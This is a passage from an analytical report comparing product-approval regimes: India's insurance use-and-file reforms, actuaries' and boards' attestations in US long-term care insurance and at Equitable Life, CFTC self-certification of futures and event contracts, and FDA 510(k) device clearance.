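Milliman's *India* (2022), written soon after the reforms, predicted that insurers would bring products to market much faster and that the approval process would focus on "more novel products". The second prediction would follow only if the products that still needed clearance were the novel ones. But under IRDAI's list, an unprecedented rider avoids advance review while a conventional savings policy goes through it.

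IRDAI does not appear to have published how many products insurers have launched under use-and-file, how many it has examined, or how many it has ordered off the market. IRDAI may also have little information itself. Under the 2023 circular, the quarterly reports covered policies sold, people insured, premiums and sums insured, but not complaints, cancellations or claims, so a product that sold well because agents misled customers would look successful.

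The number of products withdrawn would not show whether products had harmed customers. In June 2024 IRDAI told life insurers' committees to check every product on sale against the new regulations and, by 30 September, to modify or withdraw those that did not comply. Insurers may have withdrawn many products that year because the rules had changed, even if none had harmed a customer.

Complaints are also hard to interpret. The Indian Express' *How IRDAI’s latest reforms could reshape India’s insurance sector* (2026) describes mis-selling as rampant. Financial Express' *Irdai wants every insurance policy tagged to seller from January 2027* (2026) reports that every policy must identify the person who sold it from that month. Neither article attributes mis-selling to use-and-file, and an agent can mislead a customer just as easily about a product that IRDAI cleared in advance.

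A fairer test would compare complaints about product types that moved to use-and-file in 2022 with complaints about types that still needed clearance. Suppose complaints per 10,000 policies rose from 20 to 30 for the first group and from 20 to 28 for the second. Use-and-file might then account for 2 of the 10 extra complaints, because the other 8 would probably have happened anyway.

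## How reliable actuaries' and boards' attestations are

Actuaries who priced long-term care insurance in the United States certified that premiums should not need to rise, but many of them later rose sharply. At Equitable Life, a British insurer, the directors depended on an appointed actuary who was also the chief executive, and the company closed to new business in 2000. Studies of executives who certify their companies' accounts give mixed results.

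### What an actuary and a board can vouch for

To price a policy, an actuary estimates how many customers will claim, cancel or die each year, and what return the insurer will earn on their premiums. The actuary then certifies that the premiums follow from these estimates and that the work meets professional standards. Even when the actuary is honest and competent, the estimates can turn out to be wrong.

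A board attests that the insurer followed a process. Directors can confirm that the right committee approved a product, that the actuary signed off the price and that compliance staff read the wording. Most directors could not redo the actuary's calculation, and if they approve a price because the actuary certified it, their signature does not independently check it. India's product committees include the appointed actuary, which gives them more expertise but makes their approval less independent of the actuary's certificate.

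Actuaries also rely on managers. A US actuary can count an insurer's willingness to accept lower profits in bad years as part of the safety margin, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Long-Term Care Insurance Compliance with the NAIC LTCI Model Regulation* (2003). The managers then rely on figures that are based partly on their own assurances to the actuary.

Five conditions give an attestation force:

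- Data: other people can compare the statement with past claims or a list of legal requirements.
- Personal liability: the signatory stands to lose money or a career if the statement is false.
- Professional discipline: a professional body sets standards and can punish members who ignore them.
- Independence from sales: the signatory's pay and position do not depend on launching the product.
- Audit: someone tests a sample of signed statements and acts on the results.

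It also matters how often signatories refuse. Suppose that a share *b* of products are unsound, and that a signatory signs every sound product but refuses a share *r* of the unsound ones. Then:

unsound share of signed products = *b*(1 − *r*) ÷ (1 − *br*)

If 10% of products are unsound and the signatory refuses half of those, about 5.3% of signed products are unsound. If the signatory refuses only one unsound product in ten, the figure is 9.1%, so the regulator learns very little from the signature. This calculation leaves out products that firms fix or drop because they know someone will have to sign for them.

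### The long-term care rules of 2000

Actuaries price long-term care insurance decades before they can check the result. Aizawa and Ko (2023) point out in *Dynamic Pricing Regulation and Welfare in Insurance Markets* that the average buyer is 61 and most customers do not claim until they are about 80. An insurer cannot cancel a policy or raise one customer's premium because that customer's health has declined. It can raise premiums for a whole class of customers if the state agrees.

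In the 1980s and early 1990s, actuaries certified that claims would be at least a set share of premiums, usually 60%, over the life of the policies. The American Academy of Actuaries (2018) explains that regulators wanted to protect customers from overpaying. An insurer that charged too little passed the test easily. Suppose it expected to collect $1,000 and pay $600 in claims, both in today's money. If claims were $1,300 instead, they would still exceed the 60% minimum, so the actuary's certificate would remain true even though the insurer was losing money.

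In August 2000 the NAIC adopted new model rules, and 41 states introduced them between 2001 and 2012. They apply only to policies sold after a state adopted them, and they made three main changes:

1. The actuary certifies that the initial premiums are "sufficient to cover anticipated costs under moderately adverse experience" and that no increases are anticipated. This replaced the minimum loss ratio for new policies.

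2. An insurer that wants an increase must show that claims will equal at least 58% of the original premiums plus 85% of the increase, as the trade publication ThinkAdvisor's *Regulators Push Ahead on LTC Manual* (2002) describes.

3. The insurer must report its premiums and claims for at least three years after an increase.

The second rule makes it less profitable to price low and raise premiums later, even if nobody proves that the actuary made a mistake. Suppose an insurer expects $20,000 in original premiums from each customer and wants $10,000 more. Claims must come to at least $20,100 (0.58 × $20,000 + 0.85 × $10,000). The insurer can keep up to $8,400 of the original premiums for expenses and profit, but only $1,500 of the increase.

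The certificate also helped actuaries argue against managers who wanted a low price. Thomas Foley, a Florida regulator, said the NAIC meant to give actuaries "some backing" when they sought stable rates, according to ThinkAdvisor's *An Actuary Certifies* (2003). If a state approved only a lower rate than the insurer had filed, the actuary did not have to certify it.

The rules did not define "moderately adverse", and the American Academy of Actuaries told its members that they had considerable discretion over the assumptions. The Society of Actuaries (2000) reported that regulators had asked, while still drafting the rules, how anyone could satisfactorily review such a certificate.

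### Premiums before and after the rules

Premiums rose on policies sold both before and after the rules, but less on the later ones:

| Measure | Sold before the rules | Sold under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Share of plans with an increase, at the same age of plan | About 15% | About 10% |
| Average share of the requested increase that states approved | About 75% | About 55% |
| Average total increase since 2001 | 55% | 31% |
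| Median total increase since 2001 | 46% | 20% |

The first two rows come from Aizawa and Ko, who used data on increases from 2007 to 2017. The last two come from an insurance agency's figures in InvestmentNews' *States try to beat back rate increases on long-term-care policies*. The agency's comparison is biased in favor of the new rules because the later policies had been on sale for fewer years. Aizawa and Ko avoid this problem by comparing plans of the same age.

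Aizawa and Ko's results still do not show that actuaries priced the later policies better. States approved a smaller share of what insurers requested for those policies, so tougher regulators may explain some of the difference. If the certificate had made actuaries more cautious, initial premiums should have risen when a state adopted the rules. Aizawa and Ko found no significant change, though they note that shifts in the mix of insurers could have hidden one.

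By 2012 an NAIC task force had concluded that policies sold under the new rules were also having large or repeated premium increases, according to ThinkAdvisor's *NAIC Panel Calls for LTCI Model Rate Stability Updates* (2012). In a later example, Mutual of Omaha asked Maryland in 2025 for an average increase of 33.8% on a policy form whose number suggests it dates from 2013. The state approved 14.6%, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Long-Term Care Approved Rates for 2025* (2025).

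Bergerson, Duxbury and Williamson (2025), in *Long-term care rate increase survey*, surveyed 17 insurers that together account for over three-quarters of the industry's premiums. In their recent filings, these insurers asked for an average rate increase of 56%, and states approved an average of 28%. Most requested the same increase for policies sold under the old and new rules, which suggests they did not consider the newer policies much better priced.

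The oldest customers have fared worst. Some people over 85 who have held their policies for at least 25 years have had total premium increases of more than 400%, according to the NAIC (2024).

The rules may also have reduced buyers' choice. Aizawa and Ko estimate that within two years of adopting them, a state had about ten fewer plans on sale and two fewer insurers selling them. Almost all the insurers that left were small. In Aizawa and Ko's model, stricter limits on increases improve consumers' welfare by at most 0.05%, because the loss of competition cancels out most of the benefit of stable premiums.

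### Why the premiums were too low

Eaton (2016), in *Long-Term Care Insurance*, a study for the Society of Actuaries, compares the assumptions that six insurers used at three dates:

| Average assumption or result | 2000 | 2007 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers canceling each year, in later policy years | 2.8% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Yearly return on investments | 6.4% | 5.9% | 4.6% |
| Expected cost of claims, compared with 2000 | – | 17% higher | 54% higher |
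| Premium for a new policy (2000 = 100) | 100 | 125 | 215 |
| Modeled chance of a later increase | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| Average size of that increase | 34% | 18% | 10% |

Cancellations matter because the insurer usually keeps the customer's premiums and never has to pay a claim. Early long-term care actuaries had no claims history, so they borrowed assumptions from other products and expected more customers to cancel than did.

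A small error in the assumed yearly cancellation rate compounds over time. If 2.8% of customers cancel each year, 57 out of 100 remain after 20 years, ignoring deaths. If only 0.7% cancel, 87 remain, and the insurer may have to pay claims to about 50% more people. Customers also lived longer than expected. By 2014 insurers assumed death rates 20% below those they had used in 2007, which were already 10% below the 2000 level.

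Lower interest rates made the shortfall worse. $1,000 invested at 6.4% grows to about $3,460 in 20 years, but at 4.6% it grows to about $2,460. An insurer that made both errors has about 29% less money from each early premium and over 50% more customers who might claim.

In Bergerson and colleagues' survey, insurers gave similar reasons for the increases. They cited more frequent claims in 89% of filings, longer claims in 79%, fewer cancellations in 76% and longer lives in 71%. They cited investment returns in only 37%.

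### Did the certificates fail?

Many certificates from before 2000 were probably true but covered the wrong issue. The actuary had certified that customers would get enough back in claims, but not that the premiums could pay for those claims.

The later certificates are harder to judge. To avoid hindsight, Eaton estimated how likely an increase would have looked with the data available when insurers set their prices. For policies priced in 2007, when many states already required the new certificate, the estimate was 30%. Even with that chance of an increase, an actuary could certify in good faith that none was anticipated. Buyers would have learned more from the estimate than from the certificate. In reviews of Minnesota filings, insurers could not show that they had warned buyers of possible triple-digit increases, according to the Society of Actuaries (2026).

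Eaton also explains that an increase would probably affect the whole industry at once, because insurers shared the same limited data. A certificate from a second actuary at another firm would have added little assurance. By 2014 the insurers had about 70 times as much claims experience at the oldest ages as in 2000, so an actuary's attestation was more reliable then than when the product was new.

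Some of the underpricing is harder to excuse. Insurers and regulators began to notice the low cancellation rates in the late 1990s and early 2000s. In 2000 the highest premiums were twice the lowest, and Eaton says competition for customers pushed prices down. An insurer could also gain by setting a low price and raising it once customers were too old to buy a policy elsewhere. This does not prove that any particular actuary signed a certificate he or she did not believe.

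The six insurers in Eaton's study volunteered, and the study was meant to reassure agents that newer policies were safer to sell. Its 10% figure for 2014 therefore deserves more caution than its less favorable estimates for earlier years.

Most of the assumptions seem to have been reasonable but wrong. But the wording of the certificate also protected anyone who had been careless. Without a definition of "moderately adverse", a regulator could hardly prove that a certificate was false, so the threat of liability or professional discipline was weak.

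In 2014, the NAIC tightened the rules by requiring a safety margin of at least 10% in new premiums and barring insurers from using premium increases to recover past losses on claims, so an insurer that is slow to notice a problem bears more of the cost. The draft also required an actuary to sign a memorandum supporting each item in the certificate, according to ThinkAdvisor's *LTCI Rate Measure Could Expand Actuaries' Role* (2014).

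When an insurer raises premiums, the rules of 2000 require an actuary to certify that the new premiums should not need to rise again. Bergerson and colleagues, who surveyed insurers' submissions under those rules, report that only about half requested a large enough increase to support that statement, and say most states do not insist on it in practice.

### Certifying the same premiums every year

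The Insurance Compact, which keeps most long-term care filings out of its expedited queue, asks actuaries to certify premiums again every year after approval. The actuary must explain the assumptions in a full memorandum every third year, and the Compact's own actuaries review the submissions. The results for 2024 are in the Insurance Compact's *Report on Compact-Approved Individual Long-Term Care Insurance Rate Schedule Certifications* (2025):

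| Premium schedules | Certified as sufficient | Certified as possibly insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Still on sale | 36 | 1 |
| No longer on sale | 45 | 4 |

The five unfavorable certificates are evidence that actuaries do not sign automatically. An insurer whose actuary cannot certify a schedule must send the Compact a plan for restoring its margins. But none of the four companies involved was planning to ask for an increase.

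The 81 favorable results may overstate how sound the premiums are. For a policy no longer on sale, the actuary certifies only that premiums will cover costs on a best estimate, with no margin for bad luck. Schedules also leave the process once an insurer needs an increase of more than 15%, so the count omits some of the worst cases. Even so, a yearly certificate can reveal a shortfall while a small increase could still correct it.

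### Equitable Life's guaranteed annuities

Equitable Life was the world's oldest mutual life insurer, meaning its policyholders owned it. Many of them held pension policies that let them convert their savings into a yearly income at a guaranteed minimum rate. These guaranteed annuity options cost little while ordinary annuities paid more than the guarantee, but became expensive when annuity rates fell.

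Equitable tried to avoid the cost by paying a smaller final bonus to customers who used the guarantee. In an invented example, a customer retires with £100,000, including the final bonus, and a guaranteed rate of 11% a year. The guarantee should provide £11,000 a year, compared with £8,000 at a market rate of 8%. If the insurer cuts the bonus until the savings are worth £72,727, the guaranteed rate also provides £8,000, so the guarantee is worth nothing.

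In 2000 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against Equitable. The ruling left it with a £1.5 billion liability, and around 800,000 people lost money, according to *Former Equitable chief hits out at Penrose conclusions*. Equitable stopped taking new business on 8 December 2000.

The government asked Lord Penrose, a Scottish judge, to investigate. In his March 2004 report, he blamed the society's own management. Roy Ranson became the society's appointed actuary in 1982 and was also chief executive from 1991 to 1997. According to a Treasury statement in Hansard (2004), the record of Parliament, Penrose found that senior managers had failed to keep the board fully informed of the society's finances, although the appointed actuary had a clear duty to do so.

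Managers decided as early as 1983 to deal with the guarantees by cutting bonuses, but did not tell the board until 1993 or policyholders until 1995, according to an article reposted by Global Action on Aging. The non-executive directors depended entirely on Ranson for actuarial advice, so they could approve his proposals but not check them independently.

Other actuaries at Equitable saw the danger. According to the Equitable Life Inquiry, Andrew Soundy, who worked on actuarial projects, learned in late 1993 how the society was handling the guarantees and approached Ranson. Ranson was both chief executive and appointed actuary, so no separate actuary was in a position to take the warning to the board. Soundy's manager, Chris Matthews, described the risk of a conflict with policyholders in an internal paper in April 1998.

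The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government bodies, criticized the regulators for letting one person hold both posts for more than six years and called their supervision before July 1998 "passive, reactive, and complacent".

Combining the posts was only part of the problem. Managers made the 1983 decision eight years before Ranson became chief executive, and having a separate chief executive then did not ensure that the board knew about it. The directors also needed their own source of actuarial advice, or a regulator who would ask about the guarantees.

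Ranson rejected Penrose's conclusions. Chris Headdon, another former chief executive, blamed the House of Lords ruling for the crisis. The ruling did trigger it, but a board that had known about the guarantees in 1983 would have had 17 years to set money aside.

Penalties came too late to affect how Ranson behaved in office. A watchdog declined to investigate him because he was 73, retired and unlikely to work in the City again, according to Accountancy Age's *Former Equitable CEO escapes action*. Equitable's new board sued 15 former directors and its former auditors but abandoned the cases in 2005. Long-term care insurance has a similar problem, because a 45-year-old actuary who certifies a policy for 61-year-olds will be about 64 when most of the claims begin.

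Britain abolished the post of appointed actuary for life insurers at the end of 2004. Boards became responsible for valuing an insurer's liabilities, with advice from an actuary who could not also be the chairman or chief executive. Insurers whose policies shared profits through bonuses needed a with-profits actuary, who could not sit on the board. In 2006 the Financial Reporting Council, which already oversaw accountants, took over setting actuarial standards from the profession.

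These reforms addressed the conflict of interest more directly than the directors' lack of expertise. A board that signs for a valuation it does not understand still depends on its actuary, but now has a stronger reason to ask questions.

### Executives who certify company accounts

On 27 June 2002, after a series of accounting scandals, the US Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 688 large companies to certify their earnings figures by 14 August. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed that summer, made certification a regular duty and allowed prison sentences for executives who knowingly certify false accounts.

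Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem used the order as a natural experiment in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* If investors learned something new from certification, share prices should have risen at companies that certified and fallen at those that missed the deadline. They found neither effect. Haslem told Florida State University (2007) that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad".

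*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) studied the same order and found that shares in certifying companies rose, on average, by more than market movements would predict. Shares in 42 bank holding companies also gained an extra 0.3% to 0.6% on the day of certification, and the gains varied with how hard a bank was for outsiders to assess. Certification may therefore matter more when a company is harder for investors to assess.

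Share prices can show whether investors learned something from a certificate, but not whether executives took more care because they had to sign. *Do Ceo/Cfo Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies that chose to include a certificate before the law required one were less likely to use accounting choices to inflate their earnings. But honest executives may have been more willing to sign, in which case the certificate was a sign of good conduct rather than a cause of it.

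There is better evidence from India that certification can change conduct. A company with a profit of 1.98 million rupees may be tempted to report 2 million, and such rounding produces too many zeros and too few nines as the second digit of reported profits. This pattern was statistically significant in Indian companies' annual profits before the Companies Act 2013 required executives to certify them, but not afterwards. Quarterly profits, which executives did not have to certify, showed no improvement. The act also tightened the rules for auditors, who examine annual accounts more closely than quarterly ones, so certification may not explain all of the improvement.

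## Futures contracts that exchanges certify themselves

A US futures exchange can list a new contract one business day after certifying to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, that the contract complies with the law. The CFTC can delay a change to an exchange's rules because it is novel, but it can hardly ever delay a new contract for that reason. Exchanges used this procedure to launch bitcoin futures in 2017 and contracts on sports results in 2025.

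### From approval to certification

A futures contract fixes a price today for a sale at a later date. Before 2000, an exchange needed the CFTC's approval for each new contract and had to show that the contract would not be contrary to the public interest. The CFTC took this to mean, among other things, that the contract needed an economic purpose, such as helping businesses protect themselves against price changes.

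Under this test, the CFTC approved futures on barge freight rates, corporate bonds and the temperature in Atlanta. It never prohibited a contract for lacking an economic purpose, according to the history in its proposed rule, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). The test may have been useless, or exchanges may have withheld contracts they expected to fail it. Congress repealed the test in 2000 and let exchanges certify their own contracts.

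### The procedures in order

The current rules are in Part 40 of the CFTC's regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Provisions Common to Registered Entities*.

To list a new contract under section 40.2, an exchange sends the CFTC the contract's terms, an explanation of how the contract complies with the law, and a certification that it does. If the CFTC receives these by the start of business on Monday, the exchange can list the contract on Tuesday. The exchange makes the certification as an institution. Section 40.2 does not require a named officer to sign it, whereas several states require one to sign insurers' certificates.

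CFTC staff can ask for more evidence, but the exchange does not have to wait for them to review it before listing the contract. The CFTC can suspend the listing only while it pursues a case for false certification or a petition to change the contract's terms. The commissioners cannot delegate that decision to staff.

An exchange can certify some swaps (contracts whose payments depend on a rate, a price or an event) as a class and leave out the detailed explanation. Their pricing method must be identical to that of a product that an exchange has already certified or the CFTC has approved. Familiar products therefore need less paperwork, but they reach the market no sooner than new ones.

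Under section 40.3, an exchange can ask the CFTC to approve a product instead of certifying it itself. The CFTC has 45 days, and can take another 45 if the product raises "novel or complex" issues or the exchange's answers are incomplete. If it does not respond in time, the product counts as approved. Exchanges typically choose self-certification, according to the Federal Register's *Provisions Common to Registered Entities* (2024).

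A refusal also counts as presumptive evidence that the exchange cannot truthfully certify the same product, so an exchange with a doubtful contract has a reason not to request approval. But approval settles the legal question before anyone has invested in the market.

**Certifying a rule change (section 40.6).** An exchange must file most rule changes 10 business days before they take effect. During that time, the CFTC can stay a change that raises novel or complex issues, comes with an inadequate explanation or may break the law. Staff can impose this stay without a vote of the commissioners. The stay gives the CFTC another 90 days to review the change, including 30 for public comment. The change then takes effect unless the CFTC objects that it is inconsistent with the law.

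**Reviewing event contracts (section 40.11).** An event contract pays out according to whether something happens. For example, it might pay $1 if a party wins the Senate and nothing if it loses. If a contract may involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity, the CFTC can open a 90-day review and ask the exchange to suspend trading. It can do this even if many similar contracts already exist.

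| Filing | Normal wait | Extra time if novel or complex |
|---|---|---|
| New product, self-certified | 1 business day | None |
| New product, voluntary approval | 45 days | 45 days |
| Rule change, self-certified | 10 business days | 90 days |
| Change that could materially affect risk at a systemically important clearinghouse | 60 days | 60 days |

The rules therefore apply the novelty test to changes in existing contracts but not to new contracts. Suppose an exchange wants to calculate the final price of its natural gas futures in an unfamiliar way. If it amends the existing contract, it must wait 10 business days, and CFTC staff can add 90 days. If it puts the same method into a separate contract, it can list that contract the next day.

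One reason to be careful with amendments is that traders already hold the contract and cannot avoid the change. The rules are strictest for listed farm products such as wheat, where the exchange needs approval in advance to make a material change to a contract with open positions. Buyers of a new contract can at least read the terms first, but a new contract can also affect people who never trade it.

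Novelty can delay a product in one narrow case. If a contract combines features of a future and a security, the CFTC or the Securities and Exchange Commission can ask for a formal decision on which of them regulates it. That request suspends the certification until the decision.

### Bitcoin futures in December 2017

Two Chicago exchange groups, CME and Cboe, certified bitcoin futures on 1 December 2017. Cboe's began trading on 10 December and CME's a week later, when bitcoin was near what was then its record price. J. Christopher Giancarlo, then the CFTC's chairman, acknowledged that bitcoin was unlike any commodity the agency had dealt with, but novelty was not a ground for a stay under the product rules.

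The firms that clear trades objected because they could lose money on bitcoin futures even if they and their customers never traded any. A clearinghouse stands between the buyer and seller of each future and collects a deposit, called margin, from both sides. If a trader and their clearing firm cannot cover a loss, the clearinghouse can draw on a guarantee fund that all its clearing firms pay into.

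In an open letter that month, the Futures Industry Association, which represents clearing firms, complained that the exchanges had not consulted enough on margin levels, trading limits and stress tests. It also wanted a public discussion of whether bitcoin needed a separate guarantee fund. When an exchange certifies a rule change, it must describe any substantive opposing views from members that it did not adopt, but Section 40.2 does not require this for a new product.

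CFTC staff had in fact discussed the contracts with both exchanges before they certified them. In January 2018 the agency described this as a "heightened review" and listed what it had sought:

- high margins
- reports on any trader holding the equivalent of five bitcoins or more
- agreements giving the exchanges access to data from the markets where people bought and sold bitcoin itself
- regular contact with CFTC surveillance staff, and coordinated launches that they could watch minute by minute

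The margins ended up at 47% for CME and 44% for Cboe. On a contract worth $90,000, a 47% margin is $42,300, so the price would have to fall by almost half before a buyer's loss exceeded the deposit.

This was close to a full review in substance, but it depended on the exchanges' cooperation. An established exchange has more reason to cooperate than a new firm with a single idea, because it will need the CFTC's goodwill for many later filings. In May 2018, CFTC staff issued guidance asking exchanges to consult their members before listing further virtual currency contracts, which addressed part of the complaint that clearing firms had made after the first launches.

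Bitcoin lost more than 80% of its value over the following year, but apparently no losses reached the clearing firms' guarantee funds. High margins and low trading volumes probably helped. Cboe stopped adding new bitcoin contracts in 2019. The episode is mild evidence that informal review can work, but with volumes this low, it reveals little about what happens when a novel product becomes popular quickly.

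### Elections and sports

The CFTC has treated event contracts that four exchanges certified or submitted for approval differently. In March 2010 the first exchange, Media Derivatives, sought voluntary approval for futures on a film's opening-weekend revenue. The CFTC approved them in June, but Congress banned all futures on box-office receipts a month later. The contracts never traded, so no trader had to close a position.

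The later filings used self-certification:

| Exchange and filing | Contract | CFTC's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadex, reviewed from January 2012 | Control of Congress and the presidency | 90-day review | CFTC prohibited it in April 2012 |
| ErisX, December 2020 | National Football League (NFL) games, for businesses with a commercial link to them | 90-day review | Exchange withdrew it in March 2021 |
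| Kalshi, June 2023 | Control of Congress | 90-day review | CFTC prohibited it in September 2023; a court overturned the order in September 2024 |
| Kalshi, January 2025 | Sporting events, open to the public | None by November 2026 | Trading continues |

In its 2023 order against Kalshi, which runs an exchange for event contracts, the CFTC argued that betting on elections is gaming and is illegal in many states. It also found Kalshi's contracts on control of Congress contrary to the public interest. It considered the economic effects of that control too indirect for businesses to use the contracts as protection against losses, and it worried that traders might spread false information to move prices or influence voters.

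Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 a federal judge, Jia Cobb, ruled that the contracts involved neither gaming nor illegal activity. The event-contract rule lets the CFTC prohibit only contracts in the categories the rule lists, so she did not need to decide whether Kalshi's contracts harmed the public interest. The CFTC appealed but dropped the appeal in May 2025.

In 2024 the CFTC's commissioners voted 3–2 along party lines to propose treating every event contract that involved a listed activity as contrary to the public interest. Mondaq's *Proposed CFTC Events Contract Rule Creates Uncertainty, Could Stifle Markets* objected that this would replace case-by-case judgment with a blanket ban, regardless of a contract's economic use. The agency withdrew the proposal in February 2026.

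By then sports contracts had become a large business. Kalshi certified its first in January 2025, and the CFTC had still not acted by November 2026, according to Vladeck's *Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*. Sports made up more than 90% of Kalshi's trades in 2025. Trading across all CFTC-registered prediction markets exceeded $25 billion that year.

ErisX wanted to limit trading in its contracts to businesses such as bookmakers and stadium owners, but one commissioner said afterwards that CFTC staff had drafted an order prohibiting the contracts. Four years later, under the same statute, Kalshi offered sports contracts to anyone, and the CFTC did not open a review. The outcomes differed more because the agency's policy had changed than because of the filing procedure. In 2026 the CFTC also said that its reasoning in the Nadex order had been wrong.

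### The dispute in late 2026

States argue that sports contracts are gambling and that state law applies. The CFTC says the contracts are swaps, which would put them under federal control. Federal appeals courts are split. The Third Circuit found that sports contracts are probably swaps, while the Sixth and Ninth Circuits found that they probably are not, according to National Law Review's *CFTC Draws the Line Between Event Contracts and “Casino-Style Gambling Products”*. These rulings were preliminary, so none of the three courts has settled the question.

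According to NPR's *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future* (2026), New Jersey asked the court on 2 September 2026 to hear the dispute over Kalshi. Supporters of the request include 39 states, 145 tribal nations, the NFL and former CFTC chairman Gary Gensler, ReadWrite's *Event Contracts* reports. In October Utah prosecutors charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies, a day after the CFTC sued the state to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against the company.

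The CFTC has been writing rules while the courts decide. On 9 October it proposed to define event contracts on sports, politics, culture and weather as swaps. It excluded casino-style gambling from the definition through a separate rule that took effect without waiting for comments. The comment period ran until 18 November, according to Legal 500's *CFTC Moves To Draw The Line Between Event Contracts And Casino-Style Gambling* (2026). On 23 November the CFTC finalized data-reporting rules for certain event contracts that had relied on temporary staff exemptions since 2017, according to CNA's *CFTC finalises permanent data-reporting rules for event contracts*.

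An earlier proposal, from June 2026, concerns how the CFTC decides whether an event contract is against the public interest. It would keep the 90-day review and list the factors to consider, such as whether the contract's price gives useful information and how easily someone could manipulate the result. But the CFTC concedes that the law does not require an exchange to suspend trading during the review, so some contracts may trade for months before the agency prohibits them and traders' positions are closed out.

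### How often the CFTC objects

In January 2018 the CFTC said exchanges had certified more than 12,000 products since 2000, or roughly 700 a year. The CFTC and the federal regulators before it had approved fewer than 800 between 1922 and 2000. Many of the certified products were probably variations on existing ones, so the figures exaggerate the growth in new ideas.

The CFTC has used its event-contract power to prohibit products only twice, against Nadex and Kalshi, and a court overturned the second order. The agency does not seem to publish a total for stays or false-certification cases. Even a complete count would be hard to interpret, because a regulator that has one day to read a filing and needs a vote of its commissioners to stop it will challenge few contracts, whether or not they are sound.

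### The case for certification and the case against

Supporters can point to speed and to how little harm most bad contracts do. An advisory committee told the CFTC in 1976 that when a new contract fails, it usually goes untraded. Such a contract expires and leaves few people worse off, whereas a badly priced insurance policy can bind a company for 40 years. Exchanges have certified thousands of routine contracts, and few are known to have ended in disaster.

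The exchange must also watch for manipulation after launch, and it may list only contracts that traders cannot readily manipulate. CFTC staff reminded exchanges of both duties in March 2026, according to National Law Review's *Game Plan or Game Changer* (2026). These duties suit a market where the exchange sees every trade and can spot trouble sooner than a regulator reading the contract in advance.

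Critics object that the exchange earns fees from the contracts it certifies. If it refuses to list a doubtful one, a rival may certify it the next day and win the customers. The certificate meets few of the conditions for a credible attestation, since whoever signs it is not independent of sales and the regulator rarely tests it. The NFL called the CFTC's approach to sports contracts "laissez-faire" and contrasted it with the oversight of state gambling regulators.

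The argument that nobody trades bad contracts also fails when a harmful contract is popular. By the time the regulator decides, a popular market has customers, investors and lawyers, so closing it is much harder than refusing it at the start. Kalshi's sports contracts had been trading for more than a year and a half when New Jersey's case reached the Supreme Court.

Congress could give the CFTC the same 90-day stay for novel products that it has for novel rule changes. In 2017 that would have given the clearing firms a comment period before bitcoin futures began trading. It might have made no difference to sports contracts in 2025, when the CFTC chose not to open a 90-day review and ask Kalshi to suspend trading, though it could have done so.

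## Medical devices cleared by comparison with older devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most of the medical devices it reviews by comparing them with devices already on sale. Unlike a futures exchange, a device maker must wait for the regulator's decision, and a device that differs too much from older ones must go through a more demanding review. But each cleared device can become the basis of comparison for the next, so designs can end up very different from anything that doctors have tested in patients.

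### The three routes

Since 1976, FDA has sorted devices into three classes. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, are subject only to general rules on matters like manufacturing and record-keeping, and most do not need review before launch. Class II devices, such as infusion pumps, are also subject to special controls like performance standards or patient registries. Class III is for devices that support life, matter greatly to health or could pose an unreasonable risk, when the rules for the other two classes are not enough to make them reasonably safe.

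A new kind of device starts in class III by default, however harmless it looks. To avoid premarket approval, its maker must show either that it is equivalent to an existing device or that the lighter rules are enough to control its risks. The table uses figures from FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025:

| Route | Type of device | What the maker must show | FDA's target for its own review | Submissions |
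|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Comparable with one already sold | The device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one | 90 days | 4,151 |
| De Novo classification | New, with low or moderate risk | General rules and any special controls make it reasonably safe and effective | 150 days | 69 |
| Premarket approval | Highest risk | The device is reasonably safe and effective on its own evidence, usually including clinical data | 180 days, or 320 with an advisory committee | 90, including major changes to approved devices |

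About 96% of these submissions went through the 510(k) route, which is named after a section of the law. Once FDA grants a De Novo request, later makers can use that device as the comparison for a 510(k), so only the first maker has to go through the longer De Novo process.

FDA stops its clock while a maker answers questions, so the full wait is longer than its review targets. It decided 99% of 510(k)s from fiscal 2024 within 90 days on that clock, but they took an average of 139 days in total, against a goal of 124. Premarket approval applications from fiscal 2023 took an average of 302 days, against a goal of 290. MedTech Dive reports that in the first half of 2026, the average was about 156 days for 510(k)s and nearly 599 for premarket approvals. There were only 23 of those approvals, and a few very slow cases raised their average.

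### The equivalence test

The older device in the comparison is called the predicate. Reviewers work through five questions, set out in FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014):

1. Is the predicate legally on the market? It can be a device from before 28 May 1976 that does not need premarket approval, one that FDA has moved down from class III, or one that itself went through 510(k). FDA excludes a device that it removed from the market or that a court found adulterated or misbranded. A device that its maker withdrew voluntarily can still serve as a predicate.

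2. Do the two devices have the same intended use? Suppose FDA has cleared a surgical tool for destroying heart tissue, and the maker now wants to sell it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. FDA treats this as a new use. Surgeons would have to destroy tissue in a long, complex pattern, and the maker would need evidence that patients got better.

3. Do they have the same technological characteristics? If there is no significant change in materials, design, energy source or other features, the new device is equivalent and the test ends here.

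4. If the technology differs, does it raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? A laser for dissecting embryos fails if the predicate is a mechanical tool, because reviewers never had to consider what heat does to an embryo. A knee implant with a new coating can pass. Reviewers would ask whether the body tolerates the coating and whether the implant stays in place, and both questions also applied to the old coating.

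5. Are the maker's test methods acceptable, and do the results show that the new device is as safe and effective as a legally sold one?

A device that fails question 2 or 4 goes to De Novo or premarket approval. If a device fails question 5 because its data are too weak, the maker can run more tests and submit another 510(k).

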